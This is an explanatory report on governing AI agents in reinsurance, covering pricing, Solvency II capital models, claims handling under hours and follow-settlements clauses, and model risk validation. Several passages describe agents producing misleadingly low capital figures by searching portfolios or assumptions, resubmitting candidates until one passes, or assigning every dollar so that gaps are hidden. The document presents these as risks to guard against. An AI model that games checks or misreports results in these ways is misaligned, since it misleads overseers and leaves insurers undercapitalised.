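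A reinsurer should score its agent separately on the treaties its quotes would have won. It can take past renewals where it knows the final market price, have the agent quote without seeing that price, and pick out the treaties where the agent quoted below it. An expert then rereads those treaties, starting with the ones priced furthest below the market.

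## Keeping capital figures sound when agents use them

Nobody can look up the right amount of capital, because it comes from a model of losses that almost never happen. This makes a capital figure harder to check than an agent's reading of a treaty, which an expert can compare with the text to see whether the agent missed a flood endorsement. A pricing agent takes the capital figure as given, but other agents can affect it directly if the company lets them clean the model's data, write its code or propose its assumptions.

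### From the company's SCR to one treaty's price

Under the standard formula, a company uses factors and stress scenarios in the rules to calculate a capital requirement for each kind of risk, then combines the results. With an internal model, the company simulates its own business over many possible years and finds the loss it exceeds in only one year out of 200. In 100,000 simulated years, that is roughly the 500th worst result.

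The standard formula combines risks with a square root. The same formula appears in the PRA's *Solvency Capital Requirement* rules for companies that model only some of their risks:

basic SCR = √(sum over all i and j of Corrᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ) + SCR for intangible assets

Corrᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j. For example, a reinsurer that needs $700m for Florida hurricanes and $2,400m for everything else, with no correlation between the two and no intangible assets, has an SCR of √(700² + 2,400²), or $2,500m. If it adds the layer of $50m above $50m, and the storms that determine the hurricane requirement cause a total loss to that layer, the requirement rises to $750m and the SCR to $2,514.5m. The treaty's marginal capital is therefore $14.5m, close to the $15m in the original price.

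A second reinsurer also has an SCR of $2,500m, but needs $1,500m of capital for hurricanes and $2,000m for all other risks. The same layer adds $30.3m to its SCR. If the layer has a 3% chance of a total loss, the technical premium is $3.27m at the first company and $5.04m at the second.

Marginal capital also depends on what else the company is about to sign. If 20 copies of an agent each price a similar Florida layer overnight against the first company's existing portfolio, each will charge for $14.5m of capital, and their charges will cover $289m in total. But the 20 layers together raise the hurricane requirement to $1,700m and the SCR by $441m. The prices leave out the other $152m of capital, which costs $15.2m a year at 10%. The agents should price against the portfolio the company expects to hold after the renewals, and update it as brokers accept quotes.

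An error in the capital model can grow in the same way. If the model understates the capital needed for hurricane risk, hurricane treaties look cheap to write, so the company writes more of them and the shortfall grows.

### AI in capital models so far

BaFin and the Bundesbank reported in *Machine learning in risk models* (2022) that banks and insurers had hardly used machine learning to calculate their official capital requirements. Some used it to help validate a conventional model or to build a rival model for comparison.

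Newer surveys show wider use of AI in insurance but do not report its use in capital models separately. Deloitte (2025) found that 57% of insurers used AI or machine learning models, up from 53% in 2023. About 65% of the 347 European insurers in an EIOPA survey used generative AI, according to GRIP, a compliance news service. Several supervisors could not provide information on how insurers use AI, according to IAIS's *GIMAR 2025 Section 3.3* (2025). In the same report, supervisors expected model risk and explainability problems to grow more than other AI risks over the next two years.

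SCOR plans to have AI help spread catastrophe capital between regions from January 2027. Even without changing the capital model, an agent in that role could do harm by relying on the model's weakest figures.

### The tests for an internal model

A company that wants to use an internal model must satisfy its supervisor on six tests. These apply to the model whether a person or an agent did the work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) gives the details for the EU. An amended Solvency II framework applies from 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA (2026), so companies should check the wording again then.

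Under the use test, the model must play an important role in the company's decisions, which is easy to show if an agent consults it for every quote. But directors must also understand the model's structure, limitations and diversification effects, and an agent's use of the model doesn't help them do so. In the UK, they also need to know the main expert judgements behind the assumptions, not just that an agent proposed a figure, and the PRA may interview non-executive directors to check.

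A pricing agent also needs quick answers, and a full run of an internal model can be slow. The European Commission lets companies rerun only part of the model and reuse earlier results for the rest, if they can show that a full calculation would not give materially different results. They cannot use this shortcut for the official SCR. A company that gives its agent the quick version should compare the results with full runs, particularly for large treaties in regions where the company already has a lot of exposure.

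The test of statistical quality covers data, methods and assumptions. Companies must be able to justify their assumptions to the supervisor, as EIOPA's *Statistical quality standards* sets out. The detailed rules require them to explain why they rejected the relevant alternatives and to identify the circumstances in which an assumption would be false. An agent can write a fluent justification for almost any figure, so a well-written one is no longer much evidence that an actuary thought about it. The rules also require companies to specify the assumptions they make when processing data, which would include whatever an agent enters for the 4,000 houses with no construction type.

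Software from outside suppliers has to meet the same standards as the insurer's own, and the EU rules require a "detailed understanding" of it. The PRA asks for enough understanding to "provide meaningful challenge". An insurer would struggle to meet the EU standard for a commercial language model, which is another reason not to let one do the arithmetic, though it can still write code for an actuary to check.

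The calibration test ties the result to a 99.5% probability over one year. An agent can make this figure much less reliable without noticeably changing the average loss. If it cuts a run from 100,000 simulated years to 10,000 so that the job finishes overnight, the SCR depends on the worst 50 years instead of the worst 500. If it removes a $900m claim from the loss history because the figure looks like a typo, it may delete the most useful observation in the file. The PRA can require a company to run its model on benchmark portfolios with external assumptions. A company could run the same test itself after an agent has worked on the data or the code.

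Profit and loss attribution means dividing the year's actual result by business unit and type of risk, then comparing it with the risks in the model. A large unexplained amount may mean that the model leaves something out. An agent asked to explain the result may assign every dollar to a category, which would hide such a gap. The company should set the categories before the results arrive and allow the agent to leave amounts unexplained.

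In the UK, companies instead carry out an annual analysis of change to explain why the SCR moved. If it fell from $2,500m to $2,400m, perhaps $60m of the fall came from writing less business and $40m from an agent's corrections to property data. The PRA leaves companies largely free to choose the categories, so they can show the agent's corrections separately. This is worth doing because the corrections mean the company is holding less capital against the same buildings.

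The people who built or run the model must not influence its validation. Validation includes repeating calculations on the same input data and comparing the results. If an agent prepares that data, each repeat should start from the raw files, because rerunning only the simulation would miss any variation in the agent's work.

The documentation test requires that a knowledgeable outsider can understand the model and that the company can reproduce its outputs. An agent may clean the same file differently on a second run, so the company has to keep the cleaned file as well as the instructions. *How to Gain Confidence in the Results of Internal Risk Models* recommends writing each piece of code only once if possible and testing components against an exhaustive set of predefined cases. An agent that needs a currency conversion twice may write the code for it twice, and someone who later corrects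 an error in one copy may not know about the other.

### When a change needs the supervisor's approval

Every company with an internal model has a policy that separates major changes from minor ones, and its supervisor approves that policy along with the model. The supervisor must also approve major changes and changes to the policy in advance, as EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models* sets out. The company can make minor changes without the supervisor's prior approval as long as it follows the policy. In the UK, the board must approve any application for a major change, and the company reports all changes to the PRA every quarter.

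Most companies define a major change by its percentage effect on the total SCR. The PRA prefers policies that also have thresholds for individual risks, since a large change in one risk can have little effect on the total. It suggests that a fundamental change in a method or a key expert judgement could count as major whatever its effect on the SCR. Under PRA (2024) guidance, adding a new risk to the model should also normally count as major.

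None of this was written with agents in mind, but it is fairly clear how it applies to most of what they might do. The company settles borderline cases under its own policy.

| What the agent does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Uses finished results in a quote or report | No model change |
| Enters exposure data by the approved method | Data update |
| Fills gaps in the data by a new method | Minor or major, depending on the effect |
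| Rewrites code that then gives the same results | Minor |
| Proposes an assumption that an actuary adopts | The same as if the actuary had proposed it |
| Produces a figure that enters the SCR without anyone adopting it | Probably major, as a new method |

Updates to existing parameters are harder to classify. Insurers had already questioned whether such updates belonged in the change policy when EIOPA (2014) wrote its guidelines on internal models. In the German consultation, companies argued that retraining a machine learning model should not count as a model change. BaFin and the Bundesbank accepted that there was no clear line between maintenance and change, but wanted companies to justify frequent retraining thoroughly. The same question arises whenever an agent's supplier updates the underlying language model or someone edits the agent's instructions. If the agent's output feeds the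 SCR, the policy should list both as changes.

Small changes also add up, and an agent can propose many of them. Suppose a company's threshold for a major change is 5% of the SCR, and it adopts six of an agent's proposals in a year, with effects of −1.2%, +0.9%, −1.1%, +0.8%, −0.9% and +0.6%. Together they lower the SCR by only 0.9%. The PRA suggests adding the absolute values unless the company can show why changes should offset each other. The total is then 5.5%, so the company would have to apply for approval.

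A company planning to put an agent inside the capital calculation should talk to its supervisor before building it. That conversation may become less predictable in the EU, where EIOPA proposed in 2026 to delete several of its guidelines on internal models. Under one of them, supervisors should raise substantial concerns early in the approval process. In its response to the *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (Actuarial Association of Europe, 2026), the actuaries' association warned that deleting this guideline could lead to objections after a company had spent heavily on development. EIOPA had justified some deletions by saying the practices were well established, but the association replied that this might be because the guidelines exist.

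After approval, the PRA expects a senior manager at the company, usually the chief risk officer, to attest in writing each year that the model meets the requirements or that the company has a credible plan to fix any failure. To sign that statement, the manager needs a list of everything agents contributed to the model.

### The limits of back-testing

The losses that determine the SCR are so rare that it would take centuries to check an agent's work on the model by waiting to see whether the results hold up.

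If a capital model is sound, the company has a 90.5% chance (0.995²⁰) of going 20 years without a loss above the model's 1-in-200-year figure. If the model sets that figure too low, so that losses exceed it once in 100 years on average, the chance is still 82%.

Someone who starts out thinking the two models equally likely should, after 20 quiet years, put the chance that theirs is sound at 52.5%. It would take about 595 quiet years for the evidence to favour the sound model by 20 to 1. A year in which the company's loss exceeds the modelled figure is twice as likely under the lax model, but starting from even odds, one such year still leaves a one-in-three chance that the company's model is sound.

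Pooling results from many companies helps less than it seems to. Fifty reinsurers over 20 years provide 1,000 annual results, but one hurricane can hit all 50 in the same year, and few models stay unchanged for 20 years.

Testing smaller losses gives more data, though not always enough. A company's annual losses should exceed its modelled 1-in-10-year loss about twice in 20 years. If the company investigates after five or more such years, it will investigate a correct model 4% of the time. If the true frequency is one year in five, it will catch the error only 37% of the time. Passing the test would also be little evidence that the modelled 1-in-200-year loss is right, because that loss may depend on a kind of storm that caused none of the smaller losses.

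### Optimistic assumptions about profit

We can learn more from history about average profit, because every year provides an observation. In *Insurance Supervision*, a letter to chief executives dated 15 January 2026, the UK supervisor, the PRA, warned that some insurers' internal models contained assumptions about future underwriting that were "overly optimistic compared to their underwriting track record" (Truran and Khan, 2026).

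Such assumptions lower the SCR in a model that counts next year's expected profit against its losses. Take a reinsurer with $2bn of premium and an SCR of $2.5bn. Its model assumes a combined ratio of 92%, which gives an underwriting profit of $160m, but its past results average 97%, which would give $60m. If nothing else in the model changes, the SCR is about $100m too low. That is 4% of the SCR, below the 5% threshold in the earlier example, so a company without a separate rule for key judgements could treat the assumption as a minor change.

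The gap between assumed and actual profit widens as prices fall. If premiums drop by 5% for the same risks and expenses, a 97% combined ratio becomes 102%, and a model that still assumes 92% overstates profit by $192m. Truran and Khan made the same point about the weakening market and said the PRA would spend more time with the companies whose assumed and actual profits differed most. Companies that cannot justify their assumptions, including against past results, may face further action to ensure their SCRs are not materially too low.

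A company could object that ten years of results are a small sample. If its combined ratio typically varies by 10 percentage points from year to year, the ten-year average has a standard error of about three points, so part of a five-point gap could be bad luck. The company may also have dropped its worst business. These arguments are reasonable, but the PRA is right to ask for evidence, because any company with a poor record could use them to justify a better forecast.

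The letter has a separate paragraph on AI. *The PRA's 2026 Insurance Supervision Priorities* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes this as a change from previous years. Truran and Khan mention inaccurate data, reliance on suppliers and cyber risk, but do not connect AI to the optimistic assumptions. However, an agent asked to propose next year's loss ratio will probably read the business plan, which managers wrote to show that the business would improve. Its proposal may then look like independent support for the plan. The company should have the agent make a first estimate from past results and price changes alone, and explain any difference from the plan.

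### How a search makes capital look too low

An agent can also produce a figure that is far too low without making a mistake in any calculation. Suppose a portfolio manager asks it to find the mix of treaties that needs the least capital. The agent runs the model on 1,000 portfolios and recommends the one with the lowest SCR.

Each SCR is an estimate from a limited number of simulated years. With 20,000 years, only about 100 are worse than the 99.5% point. If losses twice as large are four times as rare, the standard error of the estimate is about 5%. Errors of that size are harmless on average, but the agent has picked the lowest of 1,000 estimates, which is likely to be too low. This is the winner's curse again, arising here from the company's choice among its own estimates.

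The table shows what happens if every portfolio truly needs $2,500m in capital and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The company has $5,000m of available capital, so its true solvency ratio is 200%.

| Portfolios compared | Average error of the lowest estimate | Reported SCR | Apparent solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $2,500m | 200% |
| 10 | −7.7% | $2,308m | 217% |
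| 100 | −12.5% | $2,187m | 229% |
| 1,000 | −16.2% | $2,095m | 239% |

A human analyst who compares ten portfolios has the problem too, but an agent can compare 1,000 before the next morning.

Portfolios differ in how much capital they truly need, so the search can find some real savings. Suppose their true requirements vary with a standard deviation of 2% and the estimates still have errors of 5%. The portfolio with the lowest estimate out of 1,000 will appear to need 17.5% less capital than the average portfolio but will really need about 2.4% less. On an SCR of $2,500m, the company would save $60m and believe it had saved $436m. If it then used the apparent saving to write more business, it would be worse protected than before the search. For the same reason, Dong's team of agents earned a higher return on required capital in simulation, but this is a gain only if the requirement was right.

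Running every portfolio on the same simulated years helps, because much of the error is then common to all of them and cancels out when they are compared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the search error for 1,000 portfolios falls from 16.2% to about 5.1%. Some error remains because the agent still tends to select portfolios that happen to avoid the worst storms in those simulated years.

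The company should therefore re-estimate capital for the chosen portfolio with fresh simulations that the agent did not use in its search. This removes the search error, and running 500,000 years instead of 20,000 also cuts the standard error from 5% to 1%. *Test for changes in the modeled solvency capital requirement* describes a statistical test for whether a modelled SCR has really changed. The company could apply it to the fresh runs of the old and new portfolios. Applying an ordinary test to the search runs would exaggerate the evidence for a change, because the agent chose the portfolio for its low result in those runs.

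The fresh runs must not become part of the search. If the agent can submit one candidate after another until one passes, the company is again choosing the lowest of many estimates. The company should decide in advance how many candidates may go forward to a fresh run, and keep a count of everything the agent tried.

Fresh simulations cannot correct an error in the model. If the model understates flood losses along one stretch of coast, every new run will repeat the error, and an agent looking for low capital requirements will move business to that coast. A second catastrophe model with different assumptions may reveal the error. If the first model shows a capital saving of $60m and the second shows $10m, the company should count on no more than $10m until someone explains the difference. But the two models may share the same mistake, particularly if both rely on the same short record of past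 hurricanes.

The company should therefore also limit how far it acts on an agent's advice. It might change its exposure in any region by no more than 10% at one renewal, and take no credit for a lower SCR until the validators have reviewed it. If the saving is real, the company can still take it at the next renewal.

Searching through assumptions is more dangerous than searching through portfolios, because it lowers the SCR without changing the business. There may be 20 defensible ways to fit a curve to past losses, and an agent that knows the company wants a lower SCR can find the one that gives it. The PRA already guards against this in one case. When a company uses the square-root formula above to combine a partial internal model with the standard formula, it sets upper and lower bounds for the correlations and must then choose the permitted set that gives the highest basic SCR.

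Few other assumptions have a rule like that, so an actuary has to take responsibility for each of them. The agent can collect the evidence and propose a range, listing every alternative it tried. The actuary should choose the figure and write down the reason before seeing how it affects the SCR.

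## Checking agents that handle claims

An agent that helps a reinsurer decide how much of a cedent's claim to pay works from a signed contract and a list of losses that have already happened. These are firmer than the possible future storms in a capital model. The agent can still be wrong by $10m on a single layer, because the amount depends on when each loss happened and on settlements the cedent may have made without asking the reinsurer.

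### From the cedent's notice to the reinsurer's own recovery

The cedent's first notice often gives only a rough estimate of the loss. Cedents and reinsurers commonly settle small losses in periodic accounts that net premiums against claims. Treaties often set a faster schedule for large losses, and many cedents insist on payment as soon as the reinsurer receives proof of loss, according to IRMI's *Loss notice and reporting clauses*. Claims staff therefore make their largest decisions just after a catastrophe, when they have the least time.

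After paying a claim, the reinsurer may recover part of the money from its own reinsurers. This cover is called retrocession, and a company that sells it is a retrocessionaire.

| Step | What an agent can do | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Match the loss to the right treaty, year and layer | A late reserve and a late payment |
| Coverage check | Compare the losses with the perils, territory and dates in the contract | Payment of an excluded loss, or refusal of a covered one |
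| Grouping into events | Sort losses by time and place and total them | $10m in the example below |
| Reserve | Propose how much to set aside | Wrong accounts, and a wrong price at the next renewal |
| Payment or dispute | Draft the payment or the refusal | Up to $50m overpaid, or interest and legal fees |
| Retrocession | Prepare the reinsurer's own claim | The share it fails to recover |

Of the tools described earlier, Swiss Re's program for summarising contracts is the closest to handling claims, and it only prepares material for a person. A named person should approve both payments and refusals before they go out. A wrong refusal can be expensive even though no money leaves the company when it is made. If the reinsurer wrongly withholds $45m for six months, interest at 5% comes to $1.1m before any legal fees, and the cedent may have to borrow to pay its policyholders.

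Reserves are harder to judge because early figures change so much. After a 2011 flood in Thailand hit 212 Tesco premises, Tesco claimed £125.3m, adjusters expected a payout of £90m to £100m, and the insurer, ACE, settled for £82.4m, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. An excess layer magnifies such changes. If the total loss from a storm falls by 10%, from $95m to $85.5m, the recovery from a layer covering $50m of losses above the first $50m falls by 21%, from $45m to $35.5m.

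An agent that consistently sets reserves too low does more damage than a single bad estimate. If the agent at the reinsurer with $5,000m of available capital and an SCR of $2,500m sets reserves $100m too low in total across all open claims, the true solvency ratio is about 196% instead of 200%. The pricing actuaries will also use those low figures to price treaty renewals.

### Choosing the 72-hour window

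The hours clause in a catastrophe treaty usually allows 72 or 168 consecutive hours for one event, according to the Singapore Reinsurers' Association's *Hours Clause*. Suppose a storm costs the cedent $10m, $40m, $35m and $20m on four successive days, under a treaty that counts losses within 72 hours as one event.

| Losses counted as one event | Total | Reinsurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| First three days | $85m | $35m |
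| Last three days | $95m | $45m |
| 72 hours from 6pm on the first day | $101m | $50m |
| All four days, if the treaty had no time limit | $105m | $50m |

The third row applies if $8m of the first day's losses happened after 6pm and $18m of the last day's happened before 6pm. This window uses up the whole layer, but daily totals would not show it.

Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts* shows a common wording that lets the cedent choose when the period starts, as long as it is no earlier than the first recorded loss. The cedent would then pick at least the $45m window, and an agent that insisted on the first three days would wrongly refuse $10m. Other wordings give the cedent no choice. Business Insurance's *Reinsurer seeks more precise event definition* (2001) describes one reinsurer's clause, which started the period at the cedent's first loss whenever the parties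 could not otherwise determine the number of events. The period lasted 24 hours for hail and tornadoes, 72 for storms and 168 for earthquakes. Under that rule the first three days count, so the reinsurer owes $35m and an agent that accepts the cedent's window overpays by $10m.

The paired-treaty test also works here, with two copies of a treaty that differ only in this clause. Once the agent has read the clause, an ordinary program can find the window with the largest losses. In a 96-hour storm, the program needs to check only 25 starting hours, because any later window would only leave out losses.

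The total also depends on the time of each loss. Homeowners who return after a storm may report the day they found the damage rather than the day it happened. If $4m of losses dated to the second day happened on the first, the last three days total $91m and the reinsurer owes $41m. An agent can compare reported times with wind records for each address and list the claims that don't fit, which few claims teams have time to do by hand.

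Business interruption follows a different rule. English courts considered hours clauses when an insurer claimed on its catastrophe reinsurance for nurseries that closed during Covid-19 (HFW, *Reinsurance “catastrophes” and “hours clauses”*). According to Deneys' *Aggregation, Covid-19 and hours clauses (UK)*, the court approved the example of a hotel whose interruption losses all count on the day of the physical damage. If a damaged hotel loses $6m over two months, an agent that counts only the takings lost in the first three days would leave out nearly all of the loss.

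Several other terms can change the total:

- Area and peril limits vary between contracts. One wildfire clause allows a 100-mile radius around a point the cedent selects, while another wording in Law Insider's collection allows one American state or Canadian province and those next to it.
- Losses outside the chosen period may drop out altogether. The insurer Covea's treaty expressly excluded them from the event, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Covid Business Interruption Disputes*.
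- A storm may run past the end of the contract. The 2007 treaty in Law Insider's *Exhibit 10.5* covers the entire loss if the event is in progress when the contract terminates, so an agent that splits the loss between two years' treaties would get both wrong.

The hours clause should affect the price as well as the claim. *Accounting for the Hours Clause*, by the modelling company Verisk, estimates that a 72-hour clause could raise European insurers' largest event losses by 2% to 13%, and the smaller losses that recur every two to ten years by more. The increase comes from separate storms that fall within the same 72 hours. If the pricing agent treats two such storms as separate events and the claims agent adds them together, the reinsurer pays for a risk that its price didn't include.

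The same mismatch can arise in the retrocession. Suppose a retrocessionaire covers 40% of the layer, but its contract starts the period at the first loss. The reinsurer pays $45m and expects $18m back, while the retrocessionaire calculates 40% of $35m and offers $14m. The agent should compare the two clauses before anyone signs either contract.

### The duty to follow settlements

The cedent's $95m might consist of 5,000 homeowners' claims averaging $19,000. A reinsurer that reopened every claim would repeat the cedent's work, so many contracts require it to follow the cedent's settlements. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) reports that such a clause appears in the vast majority of facultative contracts and in many treaties.

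The leading English case on follow-settlements clauses is *Insurance Company of Africa v Scor* (1985). Under such a clause, a reinsurer must follow a settlement if the claim, as the cedent recognised it, falls within the reinsurance as a matter of law, and the cedent acted honestly and took "all proper and businesslike steps". *Tokio Marine Europe Insurance Ltd v Novae Corporate Underwriting Ltd*, published by the National Archives, reproduces the test. The reinsurer is bound even if the claim later proves fraudulent, according to the legal publisher i-law.

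Later courts made the first condition easier to meet. The law firm CMS explains in *Reinsurance* that a judge in the Tokio Marine litigation felt bound by the Court of Appeal's decision in *Assicurazioni Generali SPA v CGU International Insurance Plc* (2004) to hold that the claim need only *arguably* fall within the reinsurance. The dispute arose from the Tesco flood. Tokio Marine had reinsured part of the risk and passed some of it to Novae, which argued that ACE, two contracts away, had not settled properly. A reinsurer may therefore have to defend its cedent's claims handling to its own retrocessionaire.

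These rules limit what a claims agent should look for. If it rereads 5,000 homeowners' policies and finds 300 claims it would have refused, the reinsurer has no right to reduce its payment for that reason alone. The agent should check whether the claims fit the treaty and whether the cedent handled them properly. It also has to read the clause, because some versions require the cedent to prove more.

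### When the cedent's own AI settled the claims

None of these cases concerned a settlement made by AI, so it is unclear what "proper and businesslike steps" would mean for such a settlement. Reinsurance disputes rarely reach the English courts, as HFW points out, so an answer could take years.

The cedent has a good argument that the reinsurer should pay. Insurers have always relied on outside adjusters and lawyers, whose honest mistakes reinsurers already bear under the duty to follow. In *Royal & Sun Alliance v Equitas* (2025), the court considered settlements based on legal advice that, according to the South African news site FAnews, a careful and reasonably competent lawyer could have given. By analogy, a court could ask whether a careful adjuster could have reached the same settlement as the software. The cedent could add that no reinsurer expects a senior adjuster to visit every house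 with minor roof damage.

The reinsurer can reply that the test is about the steps the cedent took, and that a correct-looking amount does not show it took any. A single system can also make the same mistake on every roof claim. Suppose the cedent's system overpaid by $7.6m, or 8% of the $95m total. The correct total is $87.4m and the correct recovery is $37.4m. The cedent bears the first $50m either way, so the reinsurer pays for the entire error. Once losses pass the attachment point, the cedent has little financial reason to look for such errors.

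A court would probably decide whether the cedent took the proper steps by looking at how it ran the system as a whole. A cedent that tested the software on past claims, capped what the software could pay on its own and had adjusters recheck a sample should be able to rely on its settlements, including some wrong ones. A cedent that switched the software on after the storm and never looked at the results is in a much weaker position. If it knew about the 8% and carried on, it would also have trouble showing that it acted honestly.

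### Claims-control and audit clauses

A reinsurer can reduce this exposure when it negotiates the treaty. A claims co-operation clause requires the cedent to consult the reinsurer or get its consent, and a claims-control clause lets the reinsurer run the claim negotiations. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Follow the settlements and claims cooperation*, either clause can take priority over the duty to follow settlements, but only if compliance is a condition precedent, meaning the cedent must comply before it can recover anything.

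Small differences in wording matter. According to a second FAnews article, the clause in the Equitas case said that the insurers and reinsurers would agree on the course to adopt, and that the insurers would not "litigate" without consent. The reinsurer argued that this also restricted settlements. The court disagreed, and Browne Jacobson's *Settlement considerations for insurers and reinsurers* explains that the court limited the clause to litigation because the text did not prohibit settling without approval. The contracts were about forty years old at the time of the judgment. HFW's *Rare reinsurance judgment handed down in English court on follow the settlements* dates them to 1981–1985. A clause that requires consent to "settlements by an adjuster" could cause a similar argument about whether it covers settlements by software.

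A reinsurer that withdraws from a settlement negotiation may still have to pay. In a Canadian case, a retrocessionaire withdrew when it disagreed with a proposed $140m settlement, and gave vague answers when the reinsurer asked why. It still had to pay its full share of $8,969,760 plus interest, according to Deneys' *Application of a follow the settlements clause (Canada)*. An agent that repeatedly tells the cedent a claim is "under review" would leave the reinsurer just as exposed. Any objection should name the claim, the clause and the missing evidence.

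It is impractical for a reinsurer to consent to each of 5,000 house claims. A treaty could instead require the cedent to disclose which claims its software may settle, cap each automated payment at an agreed amount, and report the error rate its adjusters find in those settlements. The reinsurer could keep the right to consent to any claim above, say, $250,000.

An audit clause gives the reinsurer access to the claim files. If it samples 200 of the 5,000 claims and finds an average overpayment of 8%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between claims, the 95% range for the true average is about 4% to 12%. If the claims are similar in size and total $95m, that is roughly $4m to $12m. The treaty should say whether the reinsurer may apply the sample's result to the remaining claims, because otherwise it may recover only the overpayments in the 200 sampled files.

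### Human review in name only

The best-documented disputes about automated claims decisions involve American health insurers. In the two main cases, patients allege that software decided their claims, although the insurer had promised that qualified people would.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more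 than doubled after the company began using the tool and naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs it.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversals are weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials. The evidence about staff incentives is more informative, because reviewers who risk discipline for departing from the software's projections have a strong reason to agree with it. Potter, a critic of the industry, reports from internal documents that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the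 days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

The Cigna case concerns PxDx, a process that compares treatments with preset criteria. Patients allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

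At that stage the court had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so it made no finding on whether the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions broke federal benefits law. The court dismissed three patients' claims about the process because Cigna's records showed that it had not sent them the particular letter that a PxDx denial produces.

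Neither case is due for trial before late 2027. In the UnitedHealth case, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September 2026, the court extended a deadline for the patients' experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). In the Cigna case, two named patients remain, and the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 for the class action brief. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and Humana faces a suit over nH Predict.

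Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws in 2026 on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, and six other states already had such laws, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. Three of the new laws were in force by October 2026, and the last to take effect, in Illinois, starts in 2028. A federal executive order of December 2025 is meant to override most state rules on AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*.

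State laws differ in how much they require of the human reviewer. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for denying care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer might try to satisfy that rule with a very quick human check. Texas forbids automated systems to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association's *State legislative update*, so a quick check is much less likely to be enough there.

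### How far the health cases apply to reinsurance

These patient-protection laws and the federal benefits law behind the Cigna case do not apply to a reinsurer that disputes a hurricane claim, but they can affect reinsurers indirectly. For example, a reinsurer with a 30% quota share of a health insurer's business may owe $30m if courts make that insurer pay $100m of denied claims.

The reasoning about contracts carries over better. If a treaty promises that a claims manager will review disputed losses, and the manager approves an agent's refusals in batches, the cedent can argue that no review took place. A reinsurer can use the same argument against a cedent whose adjusters "approved" thousands of automated settlements in an afternoon. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's goals, staff incentives and the work of its AI Review Board, though not the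 source code. An opponent in a reinsurance dispute would want much the same material, and a company should know what its own would show. (A later section explains how to measure whether reviewers catch errors.)

A reinsurer's hidden mistakes, however, are likely to differ from a health insurer's. Few patients appeal, so a health insurer can refuse valid claims for years without finding out. A cedent that loses $10m to a wrong refusal has lawyers and a broker, and will object within days, but it has no reason to object when the reinsurer's agent accepts the wrong window and pays $10m too much. A reinsurer should therefore focus most of its checks on the claims its agent proposes to pay.

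## Validating a model and retesting it after changes

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the supplier replaces the language model in November, or an underwriter adds one sentence to the agent's instructions, the company will price its January renewals with an untested version unless it retests the agent first. Guidance on model risk management has addressed a similar problem at American banks since 2011, and reinsurers can use most of its method.

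### The model risk cycle

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, is a good short account of how to validate a model and retest it after changes. The regulators wrote it for statistical models. Adapted to a reinsurer's agent, the cycle has seven stages.

1. The company keeps an inventory of every agent in use or development, with its owner, purpose, parts and limits. Each use needs its own entry, because a tool that one team uses to summarise wordings may be proposing prices in another.
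2. It grades each entry by importance. The Federal Reserve bases this on the model's purpose and on how much business depends on its output. An unimportant model needs little more than a watch for changes that would make it important. A summarising tool becomes important once underwriters stop opening the original wordings.
3. People who did not build the agent validate it. They need the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A validator who can write a critical report but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.
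4. A named manager approves one version for stated classes, regions and limits, with an expiry date. SR 26-2 allows for urgent cases in which a company uses a model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.
5. Staff monitor the agent in use. They track how often underwriters correct its readings, how often it refers a treaty to a person and how far its prices are from the actuaries' own.
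6. Nobody changes any part of the agent without a record and a retest, and larger changes need a new approval.
7. When the company retires an agent, it revokes the agent's logins and keeps a list of the treaties it priced. Underwriters often start from last year's price at renewal, so an agent's errors can outlast the agent.

Internal auditors check whether the cycle works. Under SR 26-2 they generally don't repeat the validators' tests.

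### What counts as the model

An agent has several parts, and different people can change each of them.

| Part | Who can change it | A change that looks harmless | Possible effect on the example layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The supplier | A newer version with better test scores | It misses the flood endorsement and quotes $3.33m instead of $4.44m |
| Settings | IT staff | Less reasoning effort, to save time | More misreadings of long wordings |
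| Instructions | Developers or underwriters | "Assume masonry if the construction type is missing" | A lower loss probability for 4,000 houses |
| Tools | IT staff or the catastrophe model's vendor | A new release of the catastrophe model | A different loss probability from the same terms |
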